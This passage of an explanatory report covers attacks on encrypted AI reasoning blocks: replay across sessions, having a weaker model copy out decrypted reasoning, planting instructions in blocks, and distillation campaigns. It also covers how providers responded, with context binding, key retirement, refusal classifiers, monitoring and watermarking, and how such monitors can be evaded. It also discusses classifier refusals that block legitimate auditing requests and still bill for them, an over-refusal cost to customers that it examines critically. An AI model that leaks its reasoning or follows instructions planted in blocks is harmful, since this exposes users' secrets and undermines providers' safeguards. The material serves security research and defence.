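Panfilov and colleagues argue that this fundamentally rules out replay and extraction. It does remove the encrypted blocks, but someone could misuse an identifier in a similar way. If a customer can continue a stored conversation with a weaker model, the server will look up the reasoning and give it to that model as readable text. The provider therefore still needs to check which account and model the request involves, but it is better placed to do so because it can compare the request with the stored conversation and see how often the customer has branched from it.

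The researchers expect storing reasoning traces to cost more and make the API significantly more complex. The text itself takes up little space, though. At about four characters per token, a 20,000-token trace is roughly 80 kilobytes, so a million traces would take up about 80 gigabytes.

Data retention is probably the bigger obstacle, because storage doesn't suit customers with zero data retention agreements. Others, like the developer in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, want to keep conversations for longer than the provider does or move them elsewhere.

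A provider could also store conversations only briefly. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a beta feature called message threads, which keeps the conversation on the server so customers can send smaller requests. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. This suits an agent working continuously, but a user who returns after a longer break would presumably have to send the whole history again, including the encrypted blocks.

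### What can break for legitimate users

In January 2026, a fault caused customers' requests containing Claude blocks moved between platforms to fail with the error "Invalid signature in thinking block". Anthropic reported that each platform worked normally on its own.

Anthropic didn't give a cause, and the incident may have been unrelated to binding. Still, a binding check that rejected valid blocks would affect customers in much the same way. A company that used Bedrock as a backup for Anthropic's own API could have hit the error just when it needed to switch. Fixing the server didn't repair the blocks customers already had in their conversation histories.

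The LiteLLM incident a month later did involve an organisation check, by OpenAI. If a program spreads its requests evenly over four deployments, each in a different organisation, three out of four follow-up requests will go to the wrong organisation. Always sending a user's requests to the same deployment would have avoided the errors, but would have limited that user to a quarter of the total capacity.

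Kankute and colleagues instead had LiteLLM label each block with the deployment it came from. LiteLLM now sends follow-up requests to that deployment, even if the deployment has reached its usual rate limit, and removes the label before passing the block to OpenAI. Their first version missed streamed responses, so some users kept getting errors until a second fix on 3 March.

Binding a block to the preceding conversation affects more programs, because many of them routinely edit the history. Anthropic's guide gives several examples of edits that make later blocks invalid under its check:

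| What the program does | Why the later blocks fail | What works instead |
|---|---|---|
| Updates the current time in the system prompt | The instructions before the blocks have changed | Add the new information in a message at the end |
| Adds a reminder for the model and deletes it from the next request | The deletion changes the history | Leave the reminder in and mark it as temporary |
| Summarises old messages but keeps recent ones with their blocks | The model wrote those blocks after the original messages, not the summary | Summarise everything, or remove the blocks from the messages it keeps |
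| Links to an image that changes, such as the latest screenshot | The link now leads to a different image | Upload a fixed copy |

Compaction on Anthropic's servers doesn't cause this problem, because the check compares the history the customer sent, not the shortened version the model receives.

When a block fails, the provider can either reject the whole request or remove the block and continue. Rejecting the request alerts developers to the problem, but it can stop an agent in the middle of a task. Anthropic warns that automatically retrying the same request will never clear the error. Removing the block keeps the agent running, though the model may have to repeat some of its work. Anthropic says that a single removal, for instance when compacting a conversation, has little effect. If a program triggers a removal on every request, the server can't reuse its cached copy of the conversation,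 and the task may cost more.

Anthropic always removes the block if the current model can't read it. This can happen even when the developer didn't choose to switch models, because a router may switch them automatically, or a safety filter may decline a request and pass it to a fallback model. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, Opus has to plan the next step without Fable's reasoning, which can make the first turn after the switch slower and more expensive. The customer does not pay for the removed reasoning.

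The reseller OpenRouter notes that the conversation check on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request, so a program could work in one test and fail in the next without any change to its code.

### Old blocks and retired keys

None of these checks can protect blocks already in circulation, because those blocks contain no user or session information to check. For the 6,708 public logs they scanned, Panfilov and colleagues see only one remedy on the provider's side, which is to retire all keys used before the fix and refuse any block encrypted with them.

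This protects every copy of a log, including copies its owner has forgotten about. It also stops customers from resuming old conversations with the reasoning intact, although they can usually continue from the visible text.

Some companies have large archives of paused work, so the researchers suggest a fixed transition period during which the server accepts both old and new blocks. Customers could also submit old transcripts, and the provider would reissue the blocks in the new format after confirming that the account owned the original session.

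It isn't clear how the provider would confirm this, since the old blocks don't identify their owners. It would need another record, such as a list of which account received which block. The provider is least likely to have one for customers with zero data retention, who are also the most likely to have kept the blocks themselves.

The transition period also leaves old logs exposed. While the server accepts a company's archived blocks, it may also accept similar blocks that a stranger found online. A longer period saves more paused work but gives attackers more time. If the old blocks record which model produced them, the provider could reduce the risk by refusing to pass them to weaker models until the transition ends.

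A provider that changed its keys regularly would constantly face a smaller version of this choice. If it introduced a new key every month and accepted only the current and previous ones, no block would work for more than about two months. Leaked logs would soon become useless to a stranger, but a customer who put a project aside for three months would also lose the model's reasoning.

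## How the providers responded to the replay reports

By the time Panfilov and colleagues published these proposals in August 2026, their attack no longer worked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all made changes in the weeks since the researchers' tests. Matthew Green had reported the same underlying weakness to OpenAI and Anthropic in May, but neither company accepted it as a security flaw.

### The first report, in May

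Green told both companies that he could replay reasoning blocks in other sessions and accounts, and that the length and timing of hidden reasoning could reveal secrets. He reported this through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, he writes that OpenAI called his report unreproducible. He sent his test scripts, but too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in replays or side channels, but might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Green took these replies as permission to publish, and his post appeared on 29 May.

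Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that, according to Green, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. That fits Anthropic's reply better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic disputed whether the effect mattered, while OpenAI disputed whether it existed. OpenAI's difficulty seeing the effect is believable, because Green found that models usually accepted a replayed block with no visible effect, so a reviewer who ran the test a few times could easily have seen nothing.

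There were also arguments for Anthropic's view. A stateless conversation works by sending old blocks back, and customers had ordinary reasons to shorten a history or switch models. Anthropic had designed its blocks to work across its own API and the cloud platforms that sell Claude, so a report that blocks still worked after being moved partly described intended behavior.

Green hadn't shown that anyone would be harmed. The social security number in his example came from a session he had set up himself, and his deliberate attempts to extract secrets mostly failed. He wrote that he had only shown that things he could get a model to output openly might also end up in the encrypted text. He thought Anthropic's decision was fine, except that it relied on application developers to be careful.

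However, a customer rarely needs to use a block from a stranger's account. Green urged the companies to stop replay between sessions and accounts even though he couldn't say what harm replay would do, because he thought it better to fix a weakness before someone exploits it. About five weeks after his post, Panfilov and colleagues were testing a way to read strangers' blocks, so his advice looks better in hindsight than the decision to wait.

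### The second report, in July and August

Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July 2026. Before publishing, they sent the three providers full technical details and preliminary results from their scan of public logs. They also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, so that the sites hosting the logs could protect the affected users. They deleted the recovered secrets after classifying and counting them.

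The researchers don't give the date of their report. The changes must have come between the early July tests and 11 August, when Green added a link to the finished paper at the top of his post.

Both reports depended on the same flaw: servers accepted valid blocks in the wrong place. The second report was harder to dismiss because the researchers had found a model that would copy out the reasoning. Green had one striking example and many replays with no visible result. Panfilov and colleagues had a fixed request that worked on Claude blocks throughout their main test, so Anthropic's staff could presumably see the effect.

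The harm was also much clearer than in Green's report. The companies were losing reasoning they had encrypted to prevent copying, and extracting 10,000 traces cost an estimated $720. Their customers' passwords and API keys were in blocks that anyone could download. Green's report pointed to the flaw behind both problems but showed neither.

All three companies acted within weeks, whereas Green's report had not led to a fix that stopped the July tests. In an advisory for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues treat this speed as proof that the problem was critical. That is too strong, since a company may also fix a flaw quickly because the fix is easy or because a paper is about to come out.

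### Whether the published attack still works

Panfilov and colleagues, who invented the attack, state that all the providers acknowledged receiving their report. They say they were "unable to launch the same attacks" afterwards, which they attribute to mitigations the providers introduced in response. This is the best evidence that the attack now fails, because people with working code and knowledge of its quirks were unlikely to fail through inexperience.

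Other accounts provide little independent evidence of a fix. On 11 August, Willison wrote that the flaw seemed to have been fixed, but he was relying on the researchers' statement. The Snyk advisory isn't independent either, because its author, Luca Beurer-Kellner, also worked on the paper. For OpenAI and Google in particular, the evidence is mainly that the researchers tried to repeat their own work and failed.

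Those attempts also can't show why the attack failed. The server might reject the block, or it might accept the request but remove the block before passing the rest to the model. The weaker model might have been trained to refuse to produce a transcript, or a filter might remove the transcript from its output. Each of these would stop the published method, but only the first two would keep a misplaced block from reaching the model.

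The difference matters most for the hidden instructions described earlier. An attacker who plants an instruction in a block wants the model to follow it and doesn't need a transcript. If a provider only trained its weaker models not to copy out reasoning, that attack could still work. The researchers' general statement covers "the same attacks", which would include this one, but their more detailed statement on reproducibility mentions only the extraction results.

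### What is known about the fix at OpenAI and Google

The only technical description of the fix that covers all three providers is one sentence in the Snyk advisory. Panfilov and colleagues say in it that tighter validation has "largely" solved the problem. They give the example of a provider hashing session information into the block, so that the block passes validation only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it. They don't say which providers do this, and a provider could have tightened validation in another way.

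An OpenAI reasoning block from after the fix still began like a Fernet token, the format Green had guessed in May. Willison included part of the block, from a request to GPT-5.6 Luna, in his post of 11 August. It begins with `gAAAAABqe6Gj`, which decodes to the number 128 followed by 1,786,487,203. Read as a timestamp, the second number is 22:26 UTC on 11 August 2026, the date of his post. The block is better evidence for Green's guess than the earlier sample from OpenAI's documentation, which was a compaction item.

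The start of the block doesn't show whether OpenAI has added a check on the conversation, because any details of the conversation could be inside the encrypted text, where the organisation ID probably was in February.

OpenAI was already checking where some blocks came from before the August paper, but its checks had gaps. The developer's 9 July note about reasoning being tied to an account was written close enough to the time of the researchers' tests that it could reflect the fix, but it could equally describe the older check.

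Google had the most to change, because in July all six Gemini models in the main comparison could use each other's blocks. The researchers' failed replay attempts suggest that Google did change something, but they don't show whether it now ties a block to its conversation, account or model.

### Anthropic's checks since September

The evidence for Anthropic is much better because the company has documented its checks. Whatever first stopped the attack appears to be undocumented, though, as Anthropic's August release notes list no change to how it validates blocks. The first documented change came on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1. The server now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the block.

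Anthropic says it binds reasoning blocks to their conversation to prevent reasoning "produced under one set of instructions" from being replayed under another, possibly adversarial, set. If the conversation history has changed, the server returns an error that includes the sentence "The block is bound to a different conversation." Developers can test this by changing an earlier message and resending the conversation, so the error is stronger evidence of a fix than a company's assurance.

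Anthropic extended the checks with each new model. The table shows how things stood in late November, and its last column gives the rules on Anthropic's own API. Anthropic offers the Mythos models only to selected organisations.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Accounts subject to the conversation check | Blocks limited to the account that produced them | Other models that can read the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
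| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Created on or after 31 August | No | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Created on or after 31 August | No | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Created on or after 31 August | Yes | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Created on or after 31 August | Yes | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
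| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | All | Yes | Each other only |

Anthropic applied the conversation check to established customers later than it had planned. In early September, it said that later models would enforce the check for all users, but the next three enforced it only for new accounts. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the first to enforce it for everyone.

Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse related to distillation there, some of it from campaigns using thousands of fake accounts. Established customers also didn't have to rewrite working programs immediately. But a competitor that opened its account before 31 August avoids the default check on four of the models in the table.

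The rule for all accounts also doesn't affect many customers with zero data retention agreements, even though they need encrypted blocks most. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so these customers can't use either model without special permission.

Anthropic introduced the account limit with Sonnet 5.5. It says the limit hinders distillers after a ban and helps protect private information in shared or leaked transcripts, a risk Panfilov and colleagues had found in public logs. This is a clear change from May, when Anthropic saw no security implications in replay.

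Anthropic doesn't mention the August paper in its explanation of the changes. It says that editing the conversation before a block could get Claude to print its reasoning, and calls this a common, publicly documented technique. The paper may have prompted the new checks or only hastened them. Anthropic was already restricting Fable 5's blocks in July, when no other Claude model the researchers tested could use them.

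The name of a setting is also a hint that the work began before the paper came out. Developers use a label ending in the date 1 August 2026 to control what happens when a block fails. Anthropic doesn't explain the date, but the date in such a label can be well before the feature's release. For example, the label for message threads ends in 12 August, and Anthropic released that feature on 2 November.

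### What the checks cost honest customers

Anthropic accepts that developers have good reasons to change a conversation's history. It thinks compaction on the customer's side is probably the most common reason programs need adjusting. As a replacement, it offers compaction on its own servers. The server version can summarise older messages, keep recent ones word for word, and prepare the summary in the background while the agent keeps working.

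Having the server remove failed blocks can significantly increase the number of output tokens, so Anthropic recommends this option only while developers update their programs. But for batches, in which a customer submits many requests to run together, Anthropic says the server removes failed blocks by default so that one edited conversation doesn't cause an error in its part of the batch.

The API always removes a block from the wrong account. The request still succeeds, but the next reply may be slower and use more tokens. Users will notice the same effect if they switch accounts during a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

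When a conversation moves down from a model such as Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, it loses its earlier reasoning. This most affects people who do the difficult part of a task with an expensive model and finish it with a cheaper one, but an attacker also needs to move the conversation in that direction.

Anthropic's rules are looser than the fix in the Snyk advisory, which would make a block work only for the model that produced it. Anthropic lets some newer models read each other's blocks and many older ones. Even Haiku 5.5, its new inexpensive model, can use reasoning from Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's online guide as of late November.

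Opus 4.8 was the researchers' main example, but Anthropic doesn't list it among the models with a conversation check or an account limit, so the attack on it must have failed for another reason. Anthropic may have a check it hasn't described, or it may rely on refusals and on software that looks for signs of distillation. There is good evidence that the published attack fails on Opus 4.8, but not that the model's blocks work only in their original context.

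### Blocks that were already online

The evidence is weakest for the claim that nobody can still decode blocks published before the fix. Panfilov and colleagues could no longer carry out their attacks, which presumably included decoding public logs, but they don't report testing those older blocks separately. They recommended that providers retire the keys for those blocks but don't say that any did.

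Anthropic's rules suggest that many old Claude blocks still work. When Anthropic introduced the account limit for Sonnet 5.5, it said that blocks from earlier models weren't affected. In the November guide, it says that blocks from one platform work on another, with the account limit as the only exception, and it gives no expiry date for older blocks.

This suits customers who return to paused projects, but it also means Anthropic's servers can probably still decrypt the Opus and Sonnet blocks in public logs. Whatever defence stopped the July attack may prevent a stranger who sends one of those blocks from getting readable text back. If someone found a way around that defence, the blocks could become readable again.

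The models available to read old blocks are also changing. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, although Haiku 4.5, the decoder in the Claude tests, was still on its list of models a few days before that date. The researchers had chosen Haiku 4.5 partly because it let developers write the first words of its answer, a feature Anthropic has removed from Haiku 5.5. Retiring weak models makes old blocks harder to exploit, but as long as newer models can read them, someone could still get one of those models to reveal the text inside.

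## Refusals, filters and account monitoring against extraction

As the hash chain example showed, context binding cannot stop customers from sending back a whole conversation unaltered and then asking the model to copy out its reasoning. Providers therefore also rely on refusals, filters and monitoring.

### Refusal training and output filters

Training a model to keep its reasoning private makes a refusal likely, but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a model refuses 99 times out of 100. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

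1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, and a hundred of them may attract attention. Still, unlike good encryption, a refusal is easier to get past with repeated attempts.

The model also has to be able to explain its work. If a customer asks why it edited a file, a useful answer will contain some of the same facts as the reasoning trace. There is no sharp line between a detailed explanation and a transcript, so a model trained to refuse more often will also refuse some ordinary questions.

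Providers can also filter outputs, and Panfilov and colleagues had to work around OpenAI's filters when they used GPT-5.6 Luna as a decoder. A filter can compare the answer with the reasoning, which the server has just decrypted, and block long matching passages. It has to allow short matches, since answers often repeat a formula or a file name from the reasoning. It will also miss a copy that the model has reworded or translated, and training another model on such a copy could still teach it most of the steps.

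A filter may also act too late. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that a refusal can arrive partway through a streamed answer and advises them to discard the incomplete text, but an attacker can keep it.

### Anthropic's refusal category for reasoning

Anthropic runs safety classifiers, software that checks for prohibited requests and can stop a response. When one detects an attempt to get the model's reasoning, the API returns a refusal in the category `reasoning_extraction`.

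As of November 2026, Anthropic lists this category for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 isn't on the list, though it also has safety classifiers. The omission may only be a gap in the documentation. If the list is accurate, Anthropic's newest inexpensive model lacks a safeguard that its stronger models have, and an inexpensive model was the weak point in July.

A prompt usually triggers the classifier by asking the model to put its reasoning in the answer, either word for word or in a fixed format. Common examples are a scratchpad section for the model to fill in before it answers, a "reasoning" field in structured output, and a running log of the model's private notes. The request may be in a tool description or the developer's standing instructions, so the end user may not know why the model refused.

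Developers can easily overlook these refusals because the API returns them as successful responses, not errors. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also distinguishes them from refusals that the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text. A developer who counts only the classifier's refusals will therefore miss some cases where a customer asked for an explanation and didn't get one.

### What refusals cost legitimate users

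Suppose an insurer uses Claude to assess claims and has it fill in a "reasoning" field so that an auditor can check each decision. This is sensible, but it closely resembles one of Anthropic's examples of prompts that trigger a refusal. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation, the evidence behind the result, or a summary of the actions the model took. The insurer could also turn on reasoning summaries.

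Neither an explanation nor a summary fully replaces the trace. The model writes an explanation for the reader, and it may not match how the model reached its decision. A summary comes from the actual reasoning but can misdescribe it, as the decoded mathematics traces showed. Most customers would probably find a clear statement of the evidence more useful than thousands of words of rough working. An auditor who wants to know whether the model considered something improper has more reason to object to the trace being hidden.

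Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to check their existing instructions for requests to show the model's thinking, because these can trigger refusals and send more requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic now recommends no fallback model for this category, so a developer who relies on its default settings gets a refusal and has to change the prompt.

The customer also pays for the refused request, even if the model produced no output. Late in a long agent session, that request may include the whole history. Anthropic charges for refusals in this category to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale, but doesn't charge for a cybersecurity refusal that comes before any output. As of September 2026, it bills for such early refusals only in categories where it has measured "low volumes of false positives", though it gives no figure.

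That claim may be true but not very reassuring. If the classifier flags the insurer's prompt, Anthropic might not count the refusal as a false positive, because the prompt does ask for reasoning. A low error rate would then show that the classifier recognises such requests, but not that the people making them want to copy Claude.

Providers also have trouble measuring errors because they rarely learn what a customer intended. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) trained an abuse detector on simulated sessions from an imaginary AI company and measured the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that finds all the abuse without false alarms. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a real safety team would have. Real abuse is probably harder to detect than simulated abuse, but the result shows how badly a company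 can misjudge a detector when its records are wrong.

Visible refusals at least let customers see what has happened. In June 2026, Anthropic faced criticism over a different safeguard, which quietly sent some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model than Fable 5. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company apologised and made these downgrades visible. Naming the category that triggered a refusal shows attackers what to change, but developers can hardly fix a prompt without that information.

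### The removal of prefilled answers

Prefilling means writing the first words of a model's answer for it. It has ordinary uses, such as starting the answer with a bracket so that the model produces structured data. It also weakens refusals, because the first few words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses. If the answer already starts with agreement, the model is more likely to comply.

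Claude models from 4.6 onwards and Mythos Preview reject any request that prefills the answer. Earlier models reject such requests only when thinking is on. Anthropic had removed prefilling from its newer models before the July tests, so the removal wasn't a response to them.

Removing prefilling makes extraction harder but does not prevent it. Panfilov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 (their decoder for Claude) and every Gemini model they tested still accepted a prefilled answer. The GPT models did not, yet one of them, Luna, still produced transcripts.

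### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Extracting a single trace does a provider little harm. A competitor needs thousands of traces or answers, and collecting that many creates a pattern the provider may be able to detect.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table lists its allegations.

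| Company | Exchanges | What the campaign targeted | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
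| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Two of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek showed Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the step-by-step reasoning behind that answer. This produces a plausible new trace rather than the hidden one, so encryption wouldn't prevent it. In a later phase, Moonshot allegedly tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual traces. Anthropic doesn't say how often Moonshot succeeded.

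MiniMax's campaign was by far the largest, and Anthropic says it detected the campaign while it was still running. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies bought access from resellers that spread requests over networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

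Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It has not published the IP addresses or metadata, so outsiders can't check the link to each company. The post includes no replies from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. A count of exchanges doesn't show how much any model improved, so it isn't enough to support Anthropic's claim that these companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

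OpenAI made a similar accusation to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security, an online publication on law and national security. It said that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google also uses request metadata to defend against distillation. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to create competing AI systems, and the company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this restriction is standard in the industry. Such terms give a provider grounds to close an account, but they do little to stop someone who already has thousands of fake accounts.

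### Looking for patterns across accounts

Anthropic's totals average about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The individual requests may look harmless too. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. The company became suspicious when it received tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

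Researchers have therefore tried to detect extraction from groups of requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that converts each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares a batch of recent requests with a batch of trusted ones and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The detector needs no examples of attacks because it sets its threshold using only past requests from honest customers. It worked well on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, including some that mixed requests from many users.

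*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested monitors on real chat traffic with simulated extraction campaigns added. Monitors that examined each account separately caught essentially no campaigns that were spread across many accounts with normal volumes. A monitor that pooled the accounts caught campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. If that rate is per week, a provider would investigate roughly one false alarm a year.

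Those campaigns sent requests that resembled a training dataset. Adding ordinary prompts to every account defeated the first version of the monitor, so the researchers built another to resist this. They also identified a case that no monitor of this kind can solve, in which a reseller passes on its real customers' requests and keeps the answers for training. The text of those requests may have exactly the same statistical pattern as honest use.

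A provider can still look at payment methods, IP addresses and timing. Anthropic says shared payment methods and coordinated timing helped expose DeepSeek's accounts. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine students and small companies may therefore have to prove more about themselves to get access.

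### Testing a finished model for signs of copying

If monitoring fails, a provider can examine the competitor's model after its release. Rawat and colleagues, who include a researcher from OpenAI, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of the same model. They give both versions text from a possible teacher, the model that the suspect may have learned from, and measure the average loss per token. The loss is lower when a model considers the text more probable. The score is

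score = loss of earlier version − loss of suspect model

Suppose that on text from teacher A, the loss falls from 1.20 in the earlier version to 0.90 in the suspect, while on text from teacher B it falls from 1.10 to 1.05. The scores are the drops in loss, 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, so A is the more likely teacher. Comparing the two versions corrects for some text being easy for any model to predict.

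This method works well when the real teacher is known to be among the candidates. It identified the teacher for all 19 models that the researchers had trained, and for seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. Identification was harder when the training included unusual instructions. In a test of four models trained this way, the method identified the teacher for two, or for three when the researchers added examples of the suspect's own writing.

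Deciding whether a model learned from any of the candidates is harder. The researchers set a threshold for the gap between the two highest scores, then tested it on models they had not used to set it.

| Test | Correct decisions | Copied models missed | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own models, familiar teacher | 63 of 76 (82.9%) | 6 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Own models, unfamiliar teacher | 46 of 76 (60.5%) | 6 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
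| Public models, familiar teacher | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The first column uses only the threshold. The other two add a stricter statistical test, which requires two sets of prompts to point to the same teacher. Even so, five false accusations in 19 cases is far too many for a dispute between companies. The method is much safer when the provider has already tested it on models that learned from the teacher in question.

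Hiding a model's reasoning makes this kind of detection harder for outsiders. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any public model. Outsiders investigating whether a company had copied Claude or GPT would face the same problem. The provider could run the test with its own traces, but they would have to trust its result or ask to see the traces.

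One sign of copying may remain even without the reasoning trace. Rawat and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters, such as special symbols, more often than other models. Four models that they trained on o1's output began to do the same. Three Gemma models that should have had no connection with o1 also showed a weaker but statistically significant effect, so the researchers treat the characters as a clue that needs other evidence.

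Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained one group of models on a teacher's reasoning and another only on reference answers, then compared a suspect model with both groups. Their test caught every copied model at a significance level of 0.02, which should mean falsely accusing about one independent model in 50. The study was preliminary and covered only one teacher and one type of suspect. As before, whoever runs the test needs the teacher's reasoning.

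A provider can also watermark its model's output in advance by adding a statistical pattern to the choice of words that a reader is unlikely to notice. A model trained on enough of this text may pick up the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this with 24 types of student model. At a 0.1% false positive rate, its method detected 45% of the copied models in one setting, compared with 1.3% for an earlier method. In a test with four different teacher models, it detected 96–100% at a 5% false positive rate. A company about to accuse a competitor would want the lower false positive rate, but would then miss many more copies.

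In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) choose the watermarked words by estimating which will leave the strongest mark on a model trained on them. They report more reliable detection with little loss of quality in mathematics, conversation and programming, even when they don't know that model's design.

A provider could put such a watermark in the hidden reasoning as well as in the answers. The watermark in the reasoning would help only against a competitor that had obtained the reasoning itself, not one that collected the visible answers and used another model to invent the steps.

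## Recovering reasoning without opening the block

A competitor can train another model to invent reasoning that fits the visible answers and summaries. An observer can also learn something about hidden reasoning from the block's size, the token count and the response time, which all increase with the length of the reasoning. Neither method requires decrypting a block or moving it elsewhere, so better encryption and context binding don't prevent them.

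### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

Zhang and colleagues developed trace inversion, the technique behind the GPT-5.4 mini experiment described at the start. It has three stages:

1. An open model with readable reasoning, called the surrogate, solves a set of questions. A language model then condenses each trace into a summary that imitates the target's style. To imitate OpenAI's summaries, it had to write three to six short sections in the first person.
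2. A second model, the inversion model, learns to write the surrogate's trace from the question, the answer and the summary.
3. The attacker sends questions to the target, passes its answers and summaries to the inversion model, and trains a student model on the traces that come back.

The second stage is ordinary language-model training. For a question *x*, a summary *b*, an answer *y* and a trace with tokens *t₁* to *tₙ*, it minimises

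loss = −Σ log p(*tᵢ* | *x*, *b*, *y*, *t₁* … *tᵢ₋₁*)

Each term is a penalty for one token of the surrogate's trace. The penalty is about 0.1 if the inversion model gave the actual next token a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gave it 10%. Over many examples, the model learns how a short summary relates to the long reasoning behind it.

In one published example, a platoon has 2 soldiers left over when it divides into brigades of 7 or of 12, and the question is how many more it needs to divide evenly both ways. The summary has four short sections and concludes that the platoon needs 82 more soldiers. A model without the special training kept the four headings and padded out the text under each. The inversion model's output was much closer to real reasoning. It tried a platoon of 86, got −2, rejected that result, and later checked the answer for platoons of 2, 86 and 170.

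The summary contains none of those steps. The inversion model generated them because it had learned from the surrogate that reasoning contains mistakes and checks. They may still be useful for training a student model to check its work, even if the target model never took them.

To test how closely such invented traces match real ones, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt traces from DeepSeek-R1, because its real traces are public. The rebuilt traces were 81% as long as the real ones, with a token-overlap F1 score of 52.76. This score is 100 if both texts use the same tokens and 0 if they share none. It ignores token order, and two texts about the same problem will share many words anyway, so it is only weak evidence that the steps match.

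Trace inversion can therefore be used to copy a skill, but not to find a password that appears only in the hidden trace or to check whether a model considered doing something improper.

### What the students learned

The table shows the percentage scores of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, after different kinds of training. GPT-5.4 mini was the target and DeepSeek-R1 was the surrogate. JEEBench contains problems from India's engineering entrance exam, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

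| Training data | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Target's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Target's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, using summaries | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 | 28.9 | 10.0 |
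| Rebuilt traces, without summaries | 71.8 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

Training on rebuilt traces raised Llama's MATH500 score from 42.1% to 52.4%, while training on summaries and answers lowered it to 16.4%. Most of the 36-point gap between the two results comes from that drop, which probably happened because the summaries and answers taught the model to skip steps.

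Qwen improved by about 5 points on MATH500 and 15 on JEEBench. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen did not improve and Llama got worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rebuilt traces read too much like mathematics to help with programming.

The last row of the table shows that training directly on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which anyone can get without querying OpenAI's models, worked about as well as inversion. This is because DeepSeek-R1 is roughly as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to help mainly when the target is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the attacker can read.

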